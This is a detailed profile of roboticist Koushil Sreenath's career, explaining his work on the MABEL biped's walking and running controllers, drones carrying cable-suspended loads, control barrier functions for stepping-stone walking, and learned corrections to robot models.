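# The career of Koushil Sreenath, from Michigan's MABEL biped to Hybrid Robotics at Berkeley

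## Michigan: a doctorate on making the MABEL robot walk and run

Koushil Sreenath is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, where he works on controlling legged and flying robots. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists his expertise as controllers that learn and fast, energy-efficient manoeuvres by robots with fewer motors than ways to move.

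### Before Michigan

Sreenath earned a bachelor's degree in engineering at the PES Institute of Technology in Bangalore in 2002 and a master's at the University of Texas at Arlington in 2005. From 2006 to 2007 he was a research engineer in the Intelligent Controls Group at Saint-Gobain's research arm in Northboro, Massachusetts. These dates come from the author biographies in *Identification of a Bipedal Robot with a Compliant Drivetrain* (Park, Sreenath and colleagues, 2011).

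His first research subject was mobile wireless sensor networks (WSNs), groups of robots that carry instruments and share readings by radio. He worked on adaptive sampling, which uses earlier readings to choose where to measure next, so that a few robots can map a large area without visiting every point. This work became a book, *Adaptive Sampling with Mobile WSN* (2011), which he wrote with Muhammad Mysorewala, Dan Popa and Frank Lewis. Popa and Lewis were professors at Arlington, according to the publisher's author notes, so the work very probably began during his master's degree.

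*Adaptive Sampling with Mobile WSN* includes a case study on mapping a forest fire. For larger groups of fixed and moving sensors, it develops a distributed filter to estimate the field. It also deals with deadlock, in which each robot waits for something that another one holds, and with sensors that have to work out their own positions. Several of the algorithms were tried in experiments.

Sreenath began work in the University of Michigan's biped laboratory in August 2007, when it had little more than a new floor and many unopened boxes. By March 2008, he and his colleagues had assembled and wired MABEL, and it was ready for controllers. He received his doctorate in electrical engineering in 2011 with the dissertation *Feedback Control of a Bipedal Walker and Runner with Compliance*. His adviser, Jessy Grizzle, chaired the committee, which also included Anthony Bloch, Arthur Kuo, Harris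 McClamroch and Semyon Meerkov. According to CITRIS, he also received a master's degree in applied mathematics from Michigan in 2011.

### Why walking is hard to control

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor usually has a motor for every joint, so its controller can make it follow almost any path. A walking robot's foot isn't bolted down. It can push on the ground but not pull on it, so too much torque at the ankle tips the foot onto its edge. The robot then has fewer motors than independent directions of motion, which makes it underactuated, meaning that it can control some of its movement only indirectly, by moving other parts.

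Humanoids such as Honda's ASIMO avoid the difficulty by keeping the standing foot flat on the floor. Sreenath describes the resulting walk as slow, flat-footed and inefficient, and says a modest push can upset it. MABEL, the Michigan robot, could not use this method because it had no ankles and its legs ended in points. In Sreenath's model, six numbers describe the robot's posture when one foot is on the ground, and four motors can change that posture.

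A walking robot is also a hybrid system, meaning that its motion is continuous between sudden changes. While a leg swings, ordinary equations of motion describe the robot. When the foot strikes the floor, the joint positions stay the same but their velocities jump, and the two legs swap roles. A controller that handles the swing perfectly can still fail over many steps if each landing moves the robot slightly further from its intended gait.

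### The robot

MABEL weighed 65 kg and stood one metre tall at the hip. It was planar, meaning it could move forwards, backwards, up and down but not sideways. A 2.25 m boom held it upright as it circled the room. Jonathan Hurst designed it as part of his own doctoral research.

All four motors sat in the torso, which kept the legs light enough to swing quickly. Cables and pulleys connected the motors to the joints. For each leg, one motor set the angle of an imaginary line from hip to toe. The other, acting through a spring, set the length of that line by bending or straightening the knee. The spring could compress but not extend past its rest length, so it cushioned landings without interfering when the leg had to lift.

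This springiness, or compliance, was a response to trouble with RABBIT, an earlier planar robot with rigid legs. RABBIT walked well, but an attempt in 2004 to make it run never produced a steady gait. Sreenath, Park and Grizzle, in *Embedding Active Force Control within the Compliant Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, attributed this partly to its motors, which had to absorb each landing and throw the body back up without the help of springs. The planned gait needed 95% of the motors' maximum torque, which left very little for correcting errors. Landings that went slightly wrong also produced poor contact with the ground.

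### The walking controller

RABBIT did leave behind a method, which Sreenath extended to a robot with springs. It starts from the virtual constraint, a relation between joints that software enforces as if a mechanical linkage joined them:

y = h(q) − h_d(θ)

Here q is the list of joint positions, h(q) gives the quantities to control, and h_d(θ) gives their target values at each point in the step. The quantity θ measures progress through the step, in place of a clock. On MABEL it was the angle between the ground and the hip-to-toe line of the standing leg, which changes in only one direction as the body passes over the foot. If someone shoves the robot forwards, θ advances faster and the target for the swinging leg moves faster with it.

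For walking, Sreenath chose four quantities to control, matching the number of motors: the torso angle, the angle and length of the swinging leg, and the position of the motor that drives the standing leg's length. He described their targets with smooth polynomial curves. An optimisation program searched for curves that gave a repeating step and used the least torque or energy per distance travelled, within the limits of the motors and the floor.

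The controller's job is to drive y to zero. Torques act on accelerations, so the torques first appear when one differentiates y twice:

ÿ = a + B·u

In this equation u stands for the four motor torques, while a and B come from the robot's equations of motion. Because B is invertible, the controller can choose

u = −B⁻¹(a + (K_D/ε)·ẏ + (K_P/ε²)·y)

Substituting this into the previous line cancels a and leaves ÿ = −(K_D/ε)·ẏ − (K_P/ε²)·y, the equation of a damped spring. With positive gains K_D and K_P, the error decays, and it decays faster when ε is smaller.

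Some motion remains even when y is exactly zero. The standing robot's state consists of twelve numbers, six positions and six velocities. The four constraints and their rates of change remove eight of them. The remaining four are two momenta, θ, and the compression of the standing leg's spring. In effect, the robot topples forward over its foot while bouncing on its leg. Control theorists call this remaining motion the zero dynamics.

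When the foot lands, the velocities jump, and the new velocities may not satisfy the constraints. If they do not, every step begins with an error that the motors must correct. If every landing instead takes a state that satisfies the constraints to another state that satisfies them, the four-number description holds from one step to the next and is called the hybrid zero dynamics. This is very useful in practice because the stability of this small system determines the stability of the whole robot, provided the controller removes errors fast enough.

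Springs generally break this property. Sreenath restored it by adjusting the target curves at each landing. The controller measured the error just after impact and added a correction that started equal to that error and faded to zero partway through the step. It treated the standing leg's motor separately, because the phase right after impact was too short for a large correction. To check stability, he compared the simulated robot's state at the same point in successive steps. For his standard gait, the largest factor by which a small disturbance changed between steps was about 0.73, so disturbances shrank by roughly a quarter each step.

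A controller can satisfy all of this and still make no use of the springs. If it dictates the length of the standing leg, the motor has to cancel whatever the spring does. Ioannis Poulakakis had already created a framework for keeping the spring's natural behaviour inside the zero dynamics, using a one-legged hopper as the test case, and Sreenath extended it to a biped. He controlled the motor's end of the spring and left the leg's end free. Shortly after landing, the motor held still and did no mechanical work, so the spring alone slowed the body's fall and pushed it back up. Once the spring had nearly relaxed, the motor turned to straighten the leg.

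### Walking experiments

Sreenath reported five walking experiments of between 78 and 265 steps. Each ended because the experimenter stopped the robot, not because it fell.

The first experiment used a simplified controller, which combined precomputed torques with an ordinary correction for position and velocity errors. MABEL walked steadily, but at 1.0 m/s instead of the intended 0.8 m/s. Sreenath suspected that the large tracking errors and the model of the landing caused the discrepancy. Reducing the simulated velocities after impact by less than 4% reproduced the measured speed, so the gait is sensitive to small changes during the few milliseconds of impact. In the second experiment, someone pushed the robot at the hip. A forward push raised its speed by about 45%, and it took around ten steps to settle, compared with three after a backward push of similar effect. Recovery from the forward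 push took longer because the robot's springs reduce the energy lost at each landing, so it sheds extra energy slowly.

The third experiment tested efficiency, measured as the motors' positive mechanical work per unit of weight and distance (lower is better). MABEL scored 0.14, against 0.38 for RABBIT and 1.60 for ASIMO. The ASIMO comparison overstates MABEL's advantage, because ASIMO balanced in three dimensions and walked without a tether. Comparing two of MABEL's own gaits is a fairer test of the control design. The optimised gait used about half the energy of an earlier one that the group had designed by hand, which scored 0.29. The optimised gait's score was still more than three times the 0.0385 that the model predicted, and friction and stretching cables accounted for much of the gap.

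Faster walking needed tighter tracking, so in the fourth experiment Sreenath ran the full hybrid zero dynamics controller on the robot in real time. Critics had often called such controllers too complex for real-time use and too dependent on an accurate model. The typical error in the torso angle fell from 1.44 to 0.89 degrees, but the torque commands became noisy and often hit their limits. For the fifth experiment, he simplified the controller by deleting the terms of B that let an error in one quantity affect the torques meant for another. The robot then reached a sustained 1.5 m/s, its fastest walk.

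That speed made MABEL the fastest walking biped from 31 October 2009 until 22 April 2010, when the robot PETMAN reached 1.97 m/s. The record was for absolute speed, and the much smaller RunBot was faster relative to its size.

### Running and active force control

The walking strategy did not work for running. With the motor held still, MABEL's stiff springs would push the robot back into the air after about 100 milliseconds on the ground. The torso made up more than 65% of the robot's mass, and the motors had almost no control over how it turned in flight, because the body's angular momentum stays nearly constant in the air. The robot therefore had to correct any tilt while a foot was on the ground, and 100 milliseconds was too short for that. Softer springs would have lengthened the contact, but a leg that landed with its knee well bent would then have collapsed.

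Sreenath and colleagues solved this by giving up a constraint. During contact they imposed three, and left the motor for the standing leg's length free to produce force according to

u = −k·(q_m − q_0)

where q_m is the motor's position. The motor now behaves like a spring with stiffness k and rest position q_0, in series with the physical one, and software can change both numbers in the middle of a step. This is what the thesis calls active force control. A low stiffness lengthens the contact with the ground. Shifting the rest position partway through it compresses the physical spring further, which supplies the push for take-off.

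The virtual spring also let the team compensate for stretch in the drive cables, which accounted for almost 80% of the knee's motion during contact under running loads. Because the cables acted as a spring in series with the virtual one, the team could adjust k until the two together had the stiffness that the design required.

Running was harder to stabilise than walking. Every running gait the optimisation found was unstable, and in the chosen one a small disturbance could grow by about 19% per step. Sreenath added an outer loop that adjusted seven settings once per step, including the landing angle of the leg, which reduced the growth factor from 1.19 to 0.84. In simulation, an error of five degrees in the bend of the leg at landing still made the controller fail, so he added another loop to widen the range of errors from which the robot could recover. He acknowledged that this loop relied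 on rules of thumb and on gains he found by repeated simulation, and he listed a principled replacement as an unsolved problem.

Early attempts to make MABEL run ended after 10 to 15 steps, when its feet slipped, its cables stretched or its speed got out of control. The first success came after the group fitted new shins with unpowered feet in ordinary running shoes. MABEL then ran 100 steps at an average of 1.07 m/s, spending 30% of each step in the air. The run stopped only because leftover code switched the robot back to walking after the hundredth step.

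With its point feet back on, MABEL ran 113 steps at an average of 1.95 m/s and a peak of 3.06 m/s before someone cut the power. At 3 m/s it spent 39% of each step in the air, and its feet cleared the ground by an estimated 7.5 to 10 cm. Its speed varied widely during the run, and when it passed 2.5 m/s, the controller's corrections could drop it below 1 m/s before the robot recovered. The run is good evidence that the controller could cope with large errors, but not that MABEL could hold 3 m/s.

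Sreenath claimed a speed record as of July 2011, but only for bipeds with knees. One-legged hopping machines with telescoping legs had reached 5.9 m/s by 1989. The fastest running humanoid that Sreenath and colleagues listed was Toyota's, at 1.94 m/s.

### Who did what, and what the boom left out

MABEL was a group project, and the acknowledgements in Sreenath's thesis show who contributed what. Hurst created the robot. Poulakakis supplied the framework for compliant hybrid zero dynamics, and Ben Morris supplied much of the theory that Sreenath used routinely. Hae-Won Park was a co-author and collaborator throughout. He was lead author of the study that measured the robot's physical parameters and modelled its cable stretch, and he led the student team that designed the feet. Alireza Ramezani, later a partner in a drone project, offered mechanical insight and supplied the hot glue that kept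 the contact switches on the feet during long runs. Sreenath designed the walking and running controllers in the thesis, including the force control, and got them running on the robot.

The boom kept MABEL from falling sideways and confined it to a circle, so the experiments did not test side-to-side balance or steering. The boom also disturbed the motion it allowed. MABEL's hips were wide for such a short boom, and the robot weighed about 10% more on its inner leg than on its outer one. The model used for design left out this difference of almost 7 kg.

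Running over rough ground remained future work, although the virtual spring had already helped the robot step down from heights of up to 5 inches (13 cm). Finding a repeating running gait with this method had been very hard even for a planar machine, and Sreenath expected that the same search might require an extremely large amount of computation for three-dimensional robots with springs.

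## Penn and Carnegie Mellon: drones carrying loads, and controllers that respect safety limits

From 2011 to 2013 Sreenath was a postdoctoral scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, where he worked with Vijay Kumar on drones that carry loads on cables. He was then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University until 2017, according to CITRIS. The drones were underactuated, like MABEL, so they posed the same basic problem.

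### Planning the load's path first

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. It has six degrees of freedom, three of position and three of rotation, but takes only four independent commands: the total thrust and the torques about three axes. The thrust always points along the drone's vertical axis, so the drone has to tilt to move sideways. A load hung on a taut cable can swing in two more directions but adds no motors, so the combined system has eight degrees of freedom and still only four commands.

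A load bolted to the frame can't swing, but its extra inertia makes the drone slow to turn, as Kotaru, Wu and Sreenath (2017) point out in *Differential-Flatness and Control of Quadrotor(s) with a Payload...*. Another option is a controller that treats the swinging load as a disturbance and resists it. In *Trajectory Generation and Control of a Quadrotor with a Cable-Suspended Load*, Sreenath, Michael and Kumar (2013) instead chose the load's path first and calculated the drone's motion from it.

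This works because the system is differentially flat, meaning its full state and inputs can be computed from a few chosen outputs and their time derivatives. Here the outputs are the load's position and the drone's heading, which together make four numbers, the same as the number of inputs.

The calculation starts with the load. If one ignores air resistance, only gravity and the cable act on it, so Newton's second law gives the cable's pull:

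T·p = m·(a + g·e)

T is the tension, p is the direction from the load to the drone, m is the load's mass and a is its acceleration. The last term is gravity, with g = 9.81 m/s² and e pointing straight up.

Suppose a drone has to accelerate a 0.1 kg load sideways at 2 m/s². The cable must supply 0.2 N sideways and 0.98 N upwards, which combine into a pull of about 1.0 N at 11.5 degrees from the vertical. A cable can pull only along its own length, so it must lean at that angle. If the cable is 1 m long, the drone has to be 20 cm ahead of the load and 98 cm above it.

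*Quadrotor with cable-suspended payload*, a derivation in the Udaan software library's documentation, gives the remaining steps. Changes in the load's acceleration determine how the cable rotates, and therefore how the drone accelerates. Newton's law for the drone then gives the thrust, whose direction determines the drone's tilt. Changes in the tilt determine the torques. The calculation uses six time derivatives of the load's position and two of the heading. The load's path must be very smooth, because a sudden jump in any of its first five derivatives would require an impossible command.

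A planner can use this to find paths on which the load swings very little, or swings widely when the task needs a fast manoeuvre. Sreenath and colleagues also designed a controller for motion in a vertical plane. It could follow a target for the drone's tilt, the cable's angle or the load's position. They proved it stable and tested it in experiments.

The formula for the cable fails when the load is in free fall, because the tension is then zero and the cable has no definite direction. The cable goes slack, and the drone and the load move independently until it tightens again, when their velocities can change abruptly. This makes the drone and its load a hybrid system, like a walking robot whose foot strikes the floor. Sreenath, Michael and Kumar showed that the flatness property extends to this hybrid system, so a planner can also handle periods when the cable is slack.

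### The 2013 best paper

In *Dynamics, Control and Planning for Cooperative Manipulation of Payloads Suspended by Cables*, Sreenath and Kumar (2013) applied the idea to several drones carrying one load. The paper won the best paper award at the 2013 Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Berlin (Robotics Foundation, *best paper* list). It was one of five nominees and had a five-minute talk (RSS, *Technical Program*, 2013).

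Kumar's group had worked on shared loads before. In *Cooperative manipulation and transportation with aerial robots*, Michael, Fink and Kumar (2009) found arrangements of robots that would hold a load still in a chosen position and orientation. The robots can move a load by stepping through a series of these arrangements. This quasi-static approach is reasonable at low speed, but it ignores the load's acceleration. In the single-drone example above, it would put the drone directly over the load, 20 cm behind where it needs to be.

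Unlike a single drone, several drones sharing a load can produce the same motion with different cable forces. The load's motion determines only the total force and torque on it. Three cables attached to a rigid load supply nine components of force, and the load's motion fixes only six combinations of them. The planner has to choose the other three, so the flat outputs must include some information about the cable forces as well as the load's path.

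Sreenath and Kumar proved flatness both for a load small enough to treat as a point and for a rigid body, as long as every cable stays taut. To handle slack cables, they treated the system as hybrid, as in the single-drone work.

Sreenath and Kumar's experiment used three quadrotors and a triangular load, according to Barakou, Tzafestas and Valavanis (2024) in *A Comparative Study of Real-Time Implementable Cooperative Aerial Manipulation Systems*. They found that trajectories from their full model were better than quasi-static ones in both simulation and experiments. This is good evidence that a planner should account for the load's dynamics, but weaker evidence of how the method would compare with other controllers that also account for them.

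### Carnegie Mellon and heavier cables

Sreenath continued this work in Carnegie Mellon's mechanical engineering department. In *Geometric control of multiple quadrotors transporting a rigid-body load*, Wu and Sreenath (2014) designed a controller to make a shared load follow a planned position and orientation. They wrote the equations in terms of rotations and directions in space instead of the usual three angles, which break down at certain orientations.

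In 2015 he received a Google Faculty Research Award in robotics, which helped fund the 2017 paper with Prasanth Kotaru and Guofan Wu. Much of the earlier work had assumed that the cable has no mass and is always taut. The paper reconsidered this assumption, which is poor when the cable is heavy compared with the load or when the tension is very low.

Kotaru and colleagues modelled the cable as a chain of short links, with the mass of each link at its end. The system remains differentially flat, so the planner can still start from the load's path. However, a chain of n links requires 2n + 4 derivatives of that path, which means six for a single link, as before, and fourteen for five links.

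A drone with a five-link cable has 16 degrees of freedom but only four commands. In simulation, the team's controller could follow a planned path even when the system started some distance from it. The team did not test it on a real drone.

### Control barrier functions

His other main subject at Carnegie Mellon was controllers that keep a robot within strict limits. The controller on MABEL drove tracking errors towards zero, but some requirements matter more than accurate tracking. A robot crossing a stream on stones must land each step on a stone, even if it has to deviate from its usual gait.

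A control barrier function, h, expresses such a limit as a number. It is zero or positive in every permitted state and negative in every forbidden one. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the remaining distance. In its simplest form, the condition on the controller is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. If α is 1 per second and the wall is 2 m away, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s. At half a metre it may approach at only 0.5 m/s, and at the wall it may not approach at all. If a disturbance pushes the robot into the forbidden region, h becomes negative and the same condition requires the controller to bring it back.

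Engineers can use this condition as a safety filter, which changes a controller's command as little as possible to keep the robot within its limits. Many times a second, a computer looks for the permitted command closest to the controller's original one. For most robot models this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve very quickly.

The same program can also require a control Lyapunov function, which measures how far the robot is from its intended motion, to decrease. The program may relax this requirement for a penalty, but it may not relax the safety condition. When the two conflict, the robot follows its intended motion less accurately.

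Barrier-function control predates Sreenath's work. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the underlying mathematics to Mitio Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside a set if h does not decrease when the system is on the boundary. In the 2000s, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie used related functions, called barrier certificates, to prove that hybrid systems were safe. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer introduced a version for control in 2007, but its condition in effect stopped h from decreasing at all. That is stricter than necessary, since a robot 2 m from a wall could not move any closer.

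Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada introduced the modern approach in 2014, for cruise control in cars, and refined it with Xiangru Xu in a 2017 paper. Sreenath had already worked with Ames, Grizzle and Kevin Galloway on control Lyapunov functions for walking robots, and controllers of that kind motivated the new barrier functions.

He and five colleagues also wrote the 2019 survey, which they presented at the European Control Conference in Naples after he had moved to Berkeley. It covers the theory and its use in walking robots, cars, Segways and teams of mobile robots. In the Segway experiment, by Ames and other colleagues, a safety filter kept the machine within 15 degrees of upright when the main controller commanded it to lean further. The Segway also stayed up after a kick that knocked it over when the filter was off. Each calculation took 0.4 milliseconds on average.

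### When the motors affect only acceleration

The basic condition does not help a controller enforce most safety limits on robots, because those limits concern position, while the motors change acceleration. Suppose a robot is at position x and h = 10 − x is its distance to a wall at 10 m. Then dh/dt is minus the robot's speed, which takes time to respond to a change in acceleration. The inequality therefore contains no motor command for the controller to choose.

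Two papers offered solutions in 2015. Wu and Sreenath dealt with limits on position, while Shao-Chen Hsu, Xu and Ames proposed a more general method that was difficult to apply to more complicated cases. In 2016 Quan Nguyen and Sreenath, both at Carnegie Mellon, introduced the exponential control barrier function, which is much easier to design. For a limit on position, it replaces the original condition with one on the second derivative:

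d²h/dt² ≥ −k₀·h − k₁·dh/dt

The second derivative does depend on the motors. A robot at 8 m, moving towards the wall at 1.5 m/s, has h = 2 and dh/dt = −1.5. With k₀ = 1 and k₁ = 2, the right-hand side is −2 + 3 = 1. Since d²h/dt² is minus the robot's acceleration, the acceleration can be at most −1 m/s², so the robot must already brake 2 m from the wall.

If the condition holds with equality, it is the equation of a damped spring. The designer must choose gains k₀ and k₁ that make h decay without oscillating, because an oscillation would carry h below zero, which here means through the wall. Gains of 1 and 2 satisfy this requirement.

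The right gains also depend on how the robot starts. If it starts at 1.5 m/s and brakes only as hard as the condition demands, its distance from the wall after t seconds is (2 + 0.5t)·e^(−t) metres, which is always positive, so the robot never reaches the wall. If it starts at 2.5 m/s with the same gains, the distance is (2 − 0.5t)·e^(−t), and the robot hits the wall after four seconds. Larger gains would prevent the collision by making the robot brake harder during the approach.

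Even well-chosen gains cannot prevent a collision if the robot can't brake hard enough. A robot that can slow down by only 0.5 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so if it is 2 m from the wall at that speed, it will hit the wall whatever its controller does. One solution is to include the stopping distance in h. The lane-keeping example in the survey by Ames and colleagues does this by subtracting the distance a car needs to cancel its sideways speed.

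Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2024), credit Nguyen and Sreenath's 2016 paper as the first to address limits that the motors affect only indirectly. This is slightly generous, since the two papers from 2015 came earlier, but later work did build on the exponential version. Wei Xiao and Calin Belta extended it by allowing nonlinear functions in place of the fixed gains. In *High Order Control Barrier Functions* (2023), they describe their version as simpler and more general.

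All these versions still have difficulties. Garg and colleagues note that it is hard to find a valid barrier function for an arbitrary system, particularly when its motors are limited or its model is uncertain. The filter also chooses the best command for the present moment, which may lead to a worse situation later. In 2026, Sreenath returned to the ways barrier functions can fail.

### Walking on stepping stones

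Nguyen and Sreenath applied the exponential version to a walking robot that must land on small, irregularly spaced footholds. *3D Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Control Barrier Functions* (Nguyen, Hereid and colleagues, 2016) reports tests only in simulation, using a model of DURUS, a humanoid built by SRI International with 23 degrees of freedom and 15 motorised joints. The simulated robot walked at 0.6 m/s while varying the length and width of its steps to match the stones.

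The foot's position matters at the instant it lands, but a barrier function limits the robot's state at every moment. The team therefore turned the requirement on landing into a limit on the foot's path through the air. To control step length, they drew two circles in the vertical plane along the direction of travel:

- The foot has to stay inside the first circle, which meets the ground at the far edge of the stone.
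- It has to stay outside the second, whose centre is below the ground and which meets the ground at the near edge.

If a foot satisfies both limits and comes down ahead of the standing foot, it must land on the stone. Two more circles controlled step width in the same way.

The ordinary gait came from hybrid zero dynamics, the method behind MABEL's walking. At each moment, a quadratic program computed the command that would keep the robot as close to that gait as the four barrier conditions and the motors' torque limits allowed. Sometimes no command could satisfy all these constraints. To make this less likely, the team let the program adjust one of the gains in the barrier condition as the robot moved.

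A controller based on one gait can vary its step length only within a limited range. To widen that range, Nguyen, Da and colleagues (2016) used five precomputed gaits, with steps from 8 to 72 cm, in *Dynamic Walking on Stepping Stones with Gait Library and Control Barrier Functions*. Before each step, the controller blended or extended these gaits to suit the distance to the next stone. Barrier functions then guided the foot during the change from one gait to another.

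This study also used simulation, with a two-dimensional model of the Michigan robot MARLO. The model handled random changes in step length between 10 and 100 cm and placed its feet to within 2 cm. Without barrier functions, the gait library failed almost every time, mainly because the feet scuffed the ground or slipped.

The following year, Nguyen, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) described a test on a physical robot, the two-legged ATRIAS, in *Dynamic walking on randomly-varying discrete terrain with one-step preview*. ATRIAS walked over stepping stones at an average of 0.6 m/s, with steps of 23 to 78 cm. In simulation, their method also handled stones up to 30 cm higher or lower than the one before. The method generated each step by blending gaits in real time, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the gait library than for the barrier functions.

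## Berkeley: his appointment, grants, honors and collaborators

Sreenath left Carnegie Mellon in 2017 for the mechanical engineering department at Berkeley. He has since become an associate professor and still held that post in February 2026, according to Stanford's announcement of a talk titled *Safety, Representations, and Generative Learning for Dynamical Systems*.

His laboratory at Berkeley is the Hybrid Robotics Group, presumably named for hybrid systems, such as a walking robot whose feet strike the ground or a drone whose cable goes slack. Some of its members had worked with him at Carnegie Mellon. Ayush Agrawal, who co-wrote the paper on the ATRIAS stepping-stone experiment, took a master's degree there before becoming Sreenath's doctoral student at Berkeley. Prasanth Kotaru, who led the work on heavy cables, also joined the group.

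His honours from this period include a Hellman Fellowship, which supports junior faculty at the University of California. The University of Minnesota's *Adventures in Learning Dynamic Legged Loco-Manipulation*, another talk announcement, also lists a best paper award from Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC), an annual conference on combining machine learning with control. The award is probably from 2020 or 2023. ML Anthology's publication list, *Sreenath, Koushil*, includes L4DC papers from 2020, 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 prize went to another team, according to L4DC's *Best paper awards*.

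### The CAREER grant

Sreenath received a CAREER grant, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to early-career faculty. The grant, number CMMI-1944722, was worth $586,096 and ran from March 2020 to February 2025. According to the NSF summary, its goal was to make legged robots as sure-footed on rough terrain as mountain goats and human parkour experts.

In the project, Sreenath set out to learn how a robot can plan its next few steps from camera images, drawing partly on how people connect vision with movement. He also wanted to find a way to make the effects of a stumble die out when the robot's steps never repeat.

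The stability test he had used on MABEL does not cover that case, because it compares the robot's state at the same point in successive steps of one repeating gait. A robot crossing a stream may need short and long steps in any order, and switching between two gaits can be unstable even if each is stable on its own. Suppose a short step turns each unit of tilt error into two units of speed error and removes any existing speed error. Suppose a long step turns each unit of speed error into two units of tilt error and removes any existing tilt error. The error disappears after two steps of the same kind, but it can quadruple every two steps if the robot alternates them.

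Sreenath proposed to prove stability using ideas from fractal theory. In that theory, a system that repeatedly applies several shrinking transformations in an arbitrary order settles into a bounded set of states, often a fractal, instead of a single cycle. A similar result for a walking robot could show that its errors stay within known limits even if its gait never repeats. The grant also included student competitions to teach dynamics and control.

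One paper it supported addressed the question about vision with a practical test. In *Vision-aided Dynamic Quadrupedal Locomotion on Discrete Terrain using Motion Libraries*, Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2021) had a Unitree A1, a 10 kg four-legged robot with three motors in each leg, cross concrete blocks separated by gaps of 7 to 18 cm. Its depth camera faced forwards and could not see the ground under the hind legs, so the robot combined earlier images into a map of the surrounding terrain. To allow for errors, it avoided stepping on the outer 5 cm of each block. The blocks were about 15 cm across on their shorter side, which left a strip only about 5 cm wide in that direction.

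The method extended the gait library from the group's work on two-legged robots. Agrawal and colleagues computed 625 trotting gaits in advance, with steps from 20 cm backwards to 20 cm forwards. As the robot moved, software blended these gaits to suit the next foothold. The blend also set the body's speed, because a robot may need to slow down on one block and speed up before a wide gap. Another layer predicted the robot's motion half a second ahead and calculated how hard each standing foot should push.

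On blocks with the gaps lined up for the left and right legs, the robot succeeded in all three runs with the full method. A simpler controller, which moved the footholds but kept the body's target speed constant, failed all three. With the gait library added, that controller succeeded in one of three. On staggered gaps, both alternatives failed every run, and the full method also had a failure after a foot slipped at the edge of a block. On randomly placed blocks, the full method succeeded in both runs.

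These numbers are small, but the results suggest that the layer choosing the foot forces mattered a great deal, since the gait library alone rarely prevented a fall. The study answers the question about vision with conventional mapping and does not draw on observations of people. The question about stability remains open, because the robot switched between gaits without repeating them and the paper contains no proof that errors die out under such switching.

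### Drones for confined spaces

Sreenath also returned to flying robots with Alireza Ramezani, his former colleague on MABEL and by then a researcher at Northeastern University. *Design, Flight Control, and Autonomous Navigation of Bioinspired Morphing Micro Aerial Vehicles* (Ramezani, Wong and Sreenath, 2023) outlined an NSF-funded project, award 2142519, to build small flying robots that change shape. Ramezani led the project, and Lawson Wong, also at Northeastern, was the third partner.

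One possible use is inspecting sewers, of which the United States has about 1.2 million miles. Ordinary drones and wheeled robots do badly in such tight spaces, and snake-like robots may need a tether. The team wanted the shape and springiness of the wings to provide much of the airflow control, leaving the motors only a supervisory role. MABEL's springs served a similar purpose, doing work that RABBIT's motors had to do.

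The project also covered indoor navigation without GPS, and paper-bird competitions that taught schoolchildren about flapping flight. The 2023 outline is a plan and contains no flight results.

### Learning to correct a model

Much of Sreenath's other work at Berkeley dealt with a weakness in the controllers he had used since Michigan, which calculate motor torques from a mathematical model of the robot. In the equation behind MABEL's controller, ÿ = a + B·u, a and B come from the model. To produce a chosen acceleration v, the controller sets the torques to u = B⁻¹(v − a).

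Suppose that every part of the real robot is three times as heavy as the model assumes. The term a stays the same, but each torque has only a third of the expected effect, so the actual motion is

ÿ = (2/3)·a + (1/3)·v

The robot reaches a third of the commanded acceleration and keeps two-thirds of the motion the controller was meant to cancel.

Sreenath worked on this problem with Claire Tomlin and Shankar Sastry, of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department. Castañeda, Wulfman and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Input-Output Linearizing Controllers for Bipedal Robots via Reinforcement Learning*, kept the original controller and added a learned correction:

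u = B⁻¹(v − a) + α(x)·v + β(x)

Here x is the robot's state, described by 14 numbers. A neural network takes these numbers and produces the 16 entries of the matrix α and the four entries of β. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward was higher when the measured acceleration was closer to v, and it included a penalty for falling. Training therefore needed measurements of the robot's motion but no accurate model of it.

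They tested the method on a simulation of RABBIT, with all its masses and inertias multiplied by 1.5 or by 3. With the original controller, the robot fell after a few steps in both cases. With the correction, which took about 20 minutes to train in the lighter case and an hour in the heavier one, it kept walking. At triple weight, a small disturbance shrank to about 0.76 of its size with each step, close to the 0.73 that Sreenath had calculated for MABEL's walk.

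Uniform extra weight is fairly easy to correct, because multiplying every torque by the same factor would cancel it exactly. In another test, the controller had the right masses, but the motors were limited to 45 newton-metres. The original controller failed after one step, while a version trained with this limit walked stably. This is better evidence for learning, since no simple rescaling would have helped.

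Castañeda and colleagues acknowledged that the method works only if the original controller keeps the robot upright for a significant part of a step. Otherwise, the network has too little useful experience to learn from. The correction also worked less well on gaits that differed from the one used in training.

### Learning to correct safety limits

An inaccurate model is a more serious problem for a safety filter, because the filter may let through a command that breaks the limit it is supposed to enforce. In the earlier example, the barrier condition required a robot approaching a wall to brake at 1 m/s². If the robot is twice as heavy as the model assumes, the same braking force slows it at only 0.5 m/s².

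In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2020), Choi, Castañeda and colleagues trained a network to correct the conditions in the filter. For each barrier function h, the network estimated the difference between the second derivative the model predicted and the robot's actual one. It did the same for the control Lyapunov function and for limits on the forces between foot and floor. A quadratic program then used the corrected conditions to choose the torques. Tomlin co-authored this paper too.

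The test combined the method with the stepping-stone problem from Carnegie Mellon. A simulated RABBIT, twice as heavy as its model, had to land each step within a 5 cm range that changed at random. Over ten runs with the uncorrected filter, it missed a stone after an average of 5.6 steps. With the learned correction, it landed all 20 steps of the reported run on the stones and stayed within the friction limit.

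The correction also worked for an error absent from training. With its links at their original masses, the 32 kg robot stayed within its limits while carrying an extra 43 to 72 kg on its torso. Unlike doubling every mass, this load changes how the robot's weight is distributed, so the network had learned something more useful than a single scaling factor.

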